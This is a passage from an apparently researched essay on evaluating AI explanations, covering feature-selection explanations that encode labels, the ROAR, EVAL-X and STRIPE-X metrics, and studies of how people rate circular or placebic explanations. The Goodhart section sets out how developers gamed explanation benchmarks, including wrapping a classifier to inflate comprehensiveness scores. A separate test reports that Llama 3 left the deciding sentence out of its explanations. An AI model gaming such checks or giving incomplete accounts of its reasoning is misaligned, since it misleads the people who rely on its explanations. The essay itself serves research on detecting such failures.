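This condition rules out more methods than a ban on encoding would. If a method chose which features to show based on a hidden, irrelevant feature, it would not encode in Puli and colleagues' sense, because its choice would give no information about the label. It would still have feature leakage, because the choice would reveal something about the hidden feature.

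Oosterhuis and colleagues tested whether existing methods leak by building a problem with ten features, each 0 or 1, and calculating the best accuracy possible without leakage for each number of features shown. Four methods, including REAL-X, exceeded that accuracy. One of them, TabNet, predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the label depended on all ten.

Their own method, SUWR, reveals features in steps. It never takes a feature back, and it bases each choice only on the values it has already revealed, so it must make the first choice without any information about the input. If a method may show only one feature, and the features can occur in any combination, the condition prevents the choice from depending on the input at all.

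A lender whose letters gave only one reason would therefore have to give everyone the same reason or pick one at random. This requirement seems too strict for refusal letters. An applicant who is told that missed payments counted most against them can infer that income counted less, which is true and useful. The inference is wrong when the applicant doesn't know how the lender chose the reason, or thinks that missed payments alone predict something that depends on a hidden feature.

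### Four ways to look for encoding

ROAR, which removes the top features and retrains a model on the rest, gives the encoding explanation in the coin example the best possible score. When c is 1, the explanation shows a, so ROAR removes a and keeps b and c. But b is irrelevant when c is 1, and c alone does not predict the label. The new model therefore does no better than chance, which under ROAR counts as proof that the explanation found everything important. According to Puli and colleagues, a test called FRESH fails because it also checks how well the unselected features predict the label.

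EVAL-X, introduced in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, looks at the selected features instead. An evaluator trains one model to predict the label from random sets of features, then gives it the features that each explanation selected. Because the sets in training were random, the model cannot learn what a particular method means by its choices. The score is the average of

log P(y | xᵥ = a)

which uses the values and ignores the fact of selection. In natural logarithms, the encoding explanation of the coins scores 0.9 × log 0.7 + 0.1 × log 0.3 ≈ −0.44. An explanation that also showed c would score 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 ≈ −0.33, so EVAL-X correctly prefers it. But an explanation that always showed a, which does not encode, would score only −0.61. EVAL-X therefore ranks the encoding explanation above an honest but less informative one.

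Puli and colleagues' solution is STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × φ

Here φ measures how much information the selection adds about the label beyond what the values give. It is zero only when the explanation does not encode. The weight α determines how heavily encoding counts, and Puli and colleagues set it to 20. For the coins, φ is about 0.102, so the encoding explanation's score drops from −0.44 to about −2.48.

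The penalty also provides a threshold for detecting encoding, because an explanation that does not encode can never score worse than a guess based only on how common each label is. With two equally common labels, that guess scores log 0.5, or −0.69, so a score below −0.69 indicates encoding.

Puli and colleagues tested the scores on images made of four patches, with two colours on the left and two photographs of cats or dogs on the right. The label recorded whether the top animal was a dog if the top colour was blue, and whether the bottom animal was a dog if the top colour was red. Higher scores are better in every column.

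| What the explanation shows | Encoding | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal it points to | none | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | none | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| One colour patch for "dog", the other for "not dog" | position-based | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best matches the prediction | prediction-based | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
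| Only the animal that the colour points to | marginal | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gives two of the encoding explanations the same score as the best non-encoding one. EVAL-X ranks that non-encoding explanation first, but ranks the same two encoding explanations above the one that always shows the bottom animal. Only STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explanations below both non-encoding ones and below −0.69.

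REAL-X, which researchers designed to prevent encoding, did not pass. When Puli and colleagues allowed it to show only one patch, in every image it showed the animal that the colour pointed to and hid the colour. The limit seems to have been important, because in tests by Oosterhuis and colleagues without one, REAL-X nearly always selected the feature that determined which others mattered. A lender that limits its explanations to one or two reasons may create the same problem.

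### Gaming the benchmarks

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed how easily a developer could get high scores on such benchmarks without improving the explanations. Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being useful once people try to maximize it.

The method used to game EVAL-X first used a classifier to label a film review positive or negative. It then selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data, without checking which words the classifier had used. An explanation counted as caught if EVAL-X's accuracy on the selected words was more than 10% below the classifier's accuracy of 92.5%.

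| Words shown | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

EVAL-X flagged explanations of one or five words but did not flag those of ten or more. A developer with access to the evaluating model could get even one-word explanations past it by searching each review for a word that made the model give the desired answer. The typical words are less arbitrary than a patient's hair colour, since a word like "superb" is a sign of a good review. But choosing them to match the prediction hides any evidence in the review for the opposite prediction, and doesn't show how the classifier decided.

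Hsia and colleagues also gamed comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence when the features an explanation ranks highest are removed. Because a review with words missing looks different from a complete one, they could wrap the classifier in a program that detected incomplete reviews and gave almost no confidence to the original answer. Complete reviews still went to the classifier, so the predictions and explanations that users would see did not change. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.38 to 0.82 for LIME and from 0.01 to 0.65 for explanations made of random words, which put the random explanations well above LIME's score without the wrapper.

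Puli and colleagues respond to Hsia and colleagues' attack on EVAL-X by distinguishing two standards. A test is a weak detector if no encoding explanation can get the best possible score, and a strong detector if every non-encoding explanation scores above every encoding one. They prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector when it uses log-probabilities. The versions that Hsia and colleagues attacked use accuracy and AUROC, a ranking measure, and can fail even as weak detectors.

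In the coin example, someone who sees only "a = 1" gives label 1 a probability of 0.7, and someone who also sees c = 1 gives it 0.9. Both predict label 1, and both are right 90% of the time when the explanation has chosen a because c is 1. The two explanations therefore score the same on accuracy, but the one that also shows c = 1 scores higher on log-probability because it justifies more confidence.

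This answers the specific attack but offers limited protection. Showing every feature always gets the best possible EVAL-X score, so a weak detector is most useful when explanations can be any length. If an explanation may show only one coin, the encoding explanation is among the best available. Most explanations have to be short, so evaluators need something closer to a strong detector.

### Llama 3 leaves out the deciding words

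Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to explanations from a language model, Llama 3. They generated 10,000 short film reviews, each describing the reviewer's day with one adjective and the film with another. A second sentence either ended the review or was an instruction to swap the adjectives. The model had to classify the opinion of the film as positive or not and pick out the words that explained its answer.

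The explanations scored −0.497 on EVAL-X and had a φ of 0.114, so the STRIPE-X score was

−0.497 − 20 × 0.114 ≈ −2.78

This is far below the threshold of −0.69. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 picked the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective did so. For example, it picked "hollow" from a review of a resplendent day and a hollow film. When the second sentence swapped the adjectives, it picked "resplendent". Both explanations suggest that one adjective alone determined the prediction, but the model must also have used the second sentence to choose between the adjectives.

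The prompt told Llama 3 to include all the words it had looked at, but also to use as few words as possible. The model may have prioritized the second instruction over the first, so the result does not show that it would leave out the deciding sentence if it were allowed more words. The reviews were also artificial, and the score covers only the five most common selection patterns.

This result is from 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. No one appears to have published the same test on a model from 2025 or 2026. Mayne and colleagues studied newer models, but they used free-text explanations, whereas STRIPE-X works on explanations that select words from the input. Puli and colleagues leave extending it to free text for future work.

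### Estimation error and the penalty weight

EVAL-X and STRIPE-X both depend on trained models, which can be wrong. Puli and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the label depends on two features and two others are pure noise. A badly trained evaluator assigns probability 1 to label 1 whenever it is given the first noise feature, and to label 0 whenever it is given the second. An explanation that selects the first noise feature when the label is 1 and the second when it is 0 then gets a perfect EVAL-X score.

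The cat-and-dog results also show signs of estimation error. The best explanation does not encode, so its penalty should be zero, but its score falls from −0.34 to −0.38. For marginal encoding, the reported scores imply a φ of about 0.023. If each photograph clearly showed a cat or a dog, the exact value would be about 0.22, so the trained models seem to have detected only about a tenth of the encoding.

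The weight of 20 made up for this. With any weight below about 12, the explanation with marginal encoding would have scored above −0.69 and gone undetected. Puli and colleagues chose 20 partly because it gave known encoding explanations worse scores than known honest ones, so the correct ranking of the images is not independent evidence that 20 is the right weight. The Llama 3 result is more robust, because any weight above about 1.7 would put the score below the threshold.

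No single weight is right for every case. Puli and colleagues prove that, for any encoding explanation and any honest one, a large enough weight ranks the honest one higher. But the required weight grows as the amount of encoding shrinks, and a very large weight magnifies any error in the estimate of φ, which can lower an honest explanation's score below the threshold. An evaluator should therefore report the EVAL-X score and φ separately, so that readers can see how much the verdict depends on the weight.

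### Explaining the data or the model

All these tests check whether an explanation predicts a label, which can be either the real outcome or the model's output. Puli and colleagues allow both, and note that researchers often fail to distinguish them. An evaluator uses recorded outcomes to test an explanation of the data, but has to use the model's own predictions to test an explanation of the model.

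The full stop in the beer review was a faithful explanation of the prediction, because the predictor used it, but a bad explanation of the data.

In the loan example, an evaluator could train EVAL-X to predict either refusals or repayment. A letter that named missed payments might score well if EVAL-X predicts refusals and badly if it predicts repayment. The list of all three attributions cannot encode the prediction through its choice of features, because it always shows all three.

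## How people judge explanations that restate a decision

EVAL-X, ROAR and similar tests need trained models, so many researchers instead ask people to read an explanation and rate how satisfying, helpful or trustworthy it is. If people reliably disliked circular explanations, low ratings would be an easy way to find them.

Ratings measure satisfaction, or how good people say an explanation is. Researchers often use them as a stand-in for reliance (how often people go along with the model) or accuracy (how often people's final decisions are right). Suppose a loan officer reviews a model's decisions, and well-written explanations lead the officer to accept 80% of both the right and the wrong ones, up from 60%. The officer is no better at telling right decisions from wrong ones, but the officer's accuracy rises from 58% to 74% if the model is right 90% of the time. If the model is right half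 the time, accuracy stays at 50%.

### An empty reason at the copying machine

The best-known evidence that people accept empty reasons comes from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 people about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The rest heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone using a copying machine. Langer and colleagues called this last reason "placebic", after the placebo.

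| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 of 15 agreed (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

A request counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person. The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small requests, but no better than giving no reason for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond automatically to anything that sounds like a reason when agreeing takes little effort, and start to pay attention to the reason itself when agreeing takes more.

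The effect for small requests amounts to five extra people in a group of 15, and one of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports two further copying-machine experiments, with 42 and 96 people, and neither reproduced the original result. People in those experiments agreed less often when given a reason like "because I don't want to wait", which suggests they were listening to it.

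A refused applicant has a lot at stake, like someone facing a large request. An employee who signs off on dozens of the model's decisions a day may be closer to someone facing a small request. The experiment also measured only whether people complied, and someone can let a stranger go first while still thinking the reason was silly.

### Circular explanations with added neuroscience

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate circular explanations. Participants read about findings from psychology, such as the "curse of knowledge", which is the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation said this happens because people have trouble taking another person's point of view. A circular one only repeated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions added that brain scans linked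 the finding to circuits in the frontal lobe, but this did not make either explanation logically stronger.

The participants were 81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations above circular ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of circular explanations, but not the experts'.

In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) repeated the experiment with 381 people, who rated explanations from −3 to +3. Good explanations averaged 0.58 and circular ones −0.13. Adding neuroscience raised ratings by about 0.2 points, as did adding superfluous words.

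In a second experiment, 260 people saw a good and a circular explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one or called them equal. They chose the good one in 63.5% of trials when neither mentioned the brain, but in 51.7% when only the circular one did. Some of the mistakes are understandable because one pair of explanations differed by only a few words.

*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap among 430 people online, who rated good explanations 0.89 on average and circular ones 0.20. It also reports ratings of a single example, collected from 887 students between 2008 and 2022. When neither explanation mentioned the brain, the students rated the good one 0.83 on average and the circular one −0.04, on a scale from −2 to 2.

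Väth and colleagues found no significant sign that experts were better than others at telling good explanations from circular ones. The online participants included 51 postdocs, lecturers and professors in neuroscience and related fields, some of whom gave circular explanations two or three points out of three. Ratings also varied about as much from one psychological finding to another as between good and circular explanations. A few ratings of one explanation are therefore not enough to tell whether it is circular, although an average over hundreds of ratings can show that people prefer good explanations.

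In 2008, Baum, Danovitch and Keil gave 5- to 10-year-olds circular and non-circular explanations of facts such as polar bears being white. Even the five-year-olds weakly preferred the non-circular ones. But growing up seems to make some people more tolerant of circularity. The magazine The Psychologist describes a 2014 study by Mercier, Bernard and Clément in which three-year-olds didn't value a circular argument more than no argument at all, but somewhat older children did, probably because they took it as a sign of authority. An applicant might take a circular explanation in a bank's letter the same way.

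### Placebic explanations from software

Malin Eiband and colleagues tested placebic explanations on users of an AI system in 2019. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that real and placebic explanations equally increased people's trust in software that recommended healthy choices.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Shymanski and colleagues cite one in which placebic explanations increased agreement with a classifier, and another in which they increased trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared real explanations with random ones and found that neither increased reported trust. Explanations lowered trust in the most accurate classifier, and people did not trust a very bad classifier whatever explanation came with it.

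Shymanski and colleagues compared explanations that restate an outcome with explanations that give a reason for it. They asked 189 Americans to choose the age at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lives. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each answer. One group of 63 saw nothing else. A second group also read a placebic explanation, which restated the outcome, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." A third group instead read an actionable explanation, for example that this person has a long lifespan and so should file later to increase the monthly payments.

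Everyone then took a test of ten new cases without help. The average error was 2.87 years in the group that had seen no explanations, 3.05 in the placebic group and 2.52 in the actionable group. The placebic group did no better than the group without explanations, and the actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group. Compared with the group without explanations, the actionable group earned a significantly larger bonus for accurate answers, but its error was not significantly lower.

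The two groups that read explanations differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale in their satisfaction with the software. The actionable explanations may have had a small advantage in ratings of how much the explanations helped participants understand, but the study was too small to tell.

The actionable explanations restated a criterion, the rule used by the pension calculator that supplied the answers. Participants did better with them because the test marked answers against the same calculator. The experiment therefore shows that people learn more from a restated criterion than from a restated outcome, even when they are equally satisfied with both. It doesn't show whether people can tell when a criterion is wrong.

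### Placebo attributions

A placebo for a feature attribution needs scores that look real but contain no information about the model. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used random numbers. They showed 796 people pairs of bar charts, each explaining how a different model had predicted the price of an Airbnb listing, and asked which model would be more accurate in the real world. They had trained one model on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, and tested both on listings from New York. Each person saw only one kind of chart: random scores, SHAP scores, or the weights of one of two simple linear models, ridge and lasso.

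| Scores in the charts | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

In the last column, SHAP's 69.5% is almost 20 points better than chance, but only about 9 points better than the placebo, which used random scores. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with random charts chose the model with the smaller prediction error on the screen, although the instructions warned against this. That strategy would have been right in six out of ten examples with 27 features and five out of ten with 19, which is very close to how often they were right.

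Random scores differ from a restated outcome because they give false information about the model. Shymanski and colleagues consider random or false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. If random scores misled people, a real attribution could outperform them without being useful. This does not seem to have happened with the Airbnb models, since people who saw random scores did no worse than chance.

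Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, used a different kind of control. They showed 320 people photographs with a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some people also saw an attribution map that highlighted the pixels that led to the label. Others saw a map from a program that highlights the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier.

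On ImageNet pictures, people were right 72.4% of the time when they saw only the model's confidence. Their accuracy was 72.6% with GradCAM and 73.9% with Extremal Perturbation, the two attribution methods, and 72.1% with the control map. The differences between the maps were not significant. On pictures of dog breeds, which most people find hard to tell apart, accuracy was 61.7% with confidence alone, 60.6% with GradCAM and 61.7% with the control map. Extremal Perturbation significantly lowered accuracy on these pictures, to 56.7%.

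Those averages include pictures that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier. For ordinary ImageNet pictures in their usual mix, people shown any of the three maps were 6 to 8 points more accurate than the classifier alone, while people shown only its confidence were 4 points more accurate. The control map also helped, so a map may be useful because it draws attention to the object, whether or not it explains the classifier. Random highlighting had a similar effect in the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed.

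### Explanations written by language models

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured satisfaction, reliance and accuracy in one experiment. Participants had finished high school, and they judged whether the language model DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most could follow an explanation but not solve the problem. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

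Each of the five groups had 25 people. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the text R1 generates before it answers, and the third saw a summary of the trace instead. The last two groups read explanations that another model wrote afterwards. The fourth group's explanations argued for the answer, while the fifth group's gave arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly | Found it helpful |
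|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |

The last column shows how often people said that the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said this most often about one-sided arguments written by a model that had not produced the answer, and least often about the trace that R1 had actually generated. But people who saw the trace judged slightly more answers correctly.

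Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results support this only in part. People who saw the trace accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but accepted wrong answers about as often. Each figure for wrong answers also comes from about 100 judgements, so the seven-point gap between no explanation and two-sided arguments could easily be chance.

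The best explanation also depends on how often the model is right. If the model were right 90% of the time and people's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same, one-sided arguments would lead to correct judgements in 71% of cases and two-sided arguments in 66%. One-sided arguments would do better because they make people accept more answers.

The helpfulness ratings seem to reflect whether people believed the answer. When people called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and were right 55.8% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of answers and were right 66.7% of the time.

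Other studies of language models also found that people's trust in an answer does not always match its quality. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people compared pairs of answers that a system had written from retrieved documents, and did not always trust the better one more. Palod and colleagues did not include a group that read an explanation that only restated the answer, such as "The answer is 12 because solving the problem gives 12." Without one, it is unclear how much of the extra acceptance came from the arguments and how much from having something to read.

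### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the model's answer, which would explain why so many explanations fail to improve decisions. If software says that 391 is not a prime number, anyone who can multiply can check this from the explanation "17 × 23". A list of scores for the digits 3, 9 and 1 would not let them check it, even if it described the software perfectly. Fok and Weld also point out that most decisions are hard to verify whatever the explanation.

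Palod and colleagues' results by familiarity fit this idea. People who said they knew the solution to a problem judged 80.0% of answers correctly with no explanation. People who said they could not solve it judged 46.7% correctly with no explanation and 51.2% with a one-sided argument, both about the same as guessing.

By this standard, a letter that restates the lender's criterion lets our applicant check the facts in their file and the arithmetic, but not whether the refusal was right.

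### The case for ratings

Satisfaction is sometimes the goal of an explanation. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) list at least five purposes of explanations, including getting people to adopt a system and keeping customers satisfied. A company that wants to know whether customers like its letters should ask them. Ratings can also show that a letter is confusing, which a measure of faithfulness would miss.

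Ratings contain some information about quality. In all the experiments with psychological findings, people on average preferred good explanations to circular ones. In the pension experiment, people who thought the explanations had helped them understand tended to make smaller errors (correlation −0.32). Shymanski and colleagues suggest that people may have rated the explanations more highly because they were doing well, whichever kind they had read.

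The main objection to relying on ratings is that readers also reward features that don't support the decision. Length and irrelevant neuroscience both raise ratings, and *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that a vacuous label for the thing being explained also raises them, much like saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". People also misjudge their own understanding. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated their understanding of a system lower after taking a test on it, so researchers should probably collect such ratings after a test.

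Testing whether people can predict the model is better than collecting ratings, but it doesn't fully replace watching them make real decisions with the model's help. Zana Buçinca and colleagues argued in 2020 that neither ratings nor prediction tasks reliably show how well people will perform when making those decisions.

### Adding a restated outcome as a control

A better study would compare each explanation with a restatement of the outcome and measure what people decide. A lender could use the 1,000 borrowers from the month when it approved everyone, because it knows which of them repaid. Loan officers would see an application and the model's decision, then say whether they would lend. One group would see nothing else. A second would also read something like "After considering all the information provided, the model found that this application did not reach the required score." A third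 would instead read the attributions, written at the same length and in the same style.

If officers with the attributions decide no better than those with the restated outcome, the attributions have not helped, even if the officers like them. The researchers should report acceptance separately for right and wrong verdicts, because otherwise an explanation that makes officers agree more often will look good whenever the model is usually right. They would need about 800 independent judgements of wrong verdicts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-percentage-point difference in how often officers accept them.

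This control is less useful for restated criteria. An explanation such as "We take off five points for each missed payment" would easily beat a restated outcome at helping people predict the model, as the actionable explanations did in the pension experiment. To find out whether officers mistake such a description for a justification, researchers could give half of them attributions from the model the lender intended, which takes off half a point for each missed payment, and half attributions from the model with the typing error, which takes off five. Both sets of attributions would be faithful to their models. If officers accept wrong refusals from the mistyped model more often when they see the attributions than when they see only the restated outcome, they are treating an accurate account of the rule as a reason to follow it.
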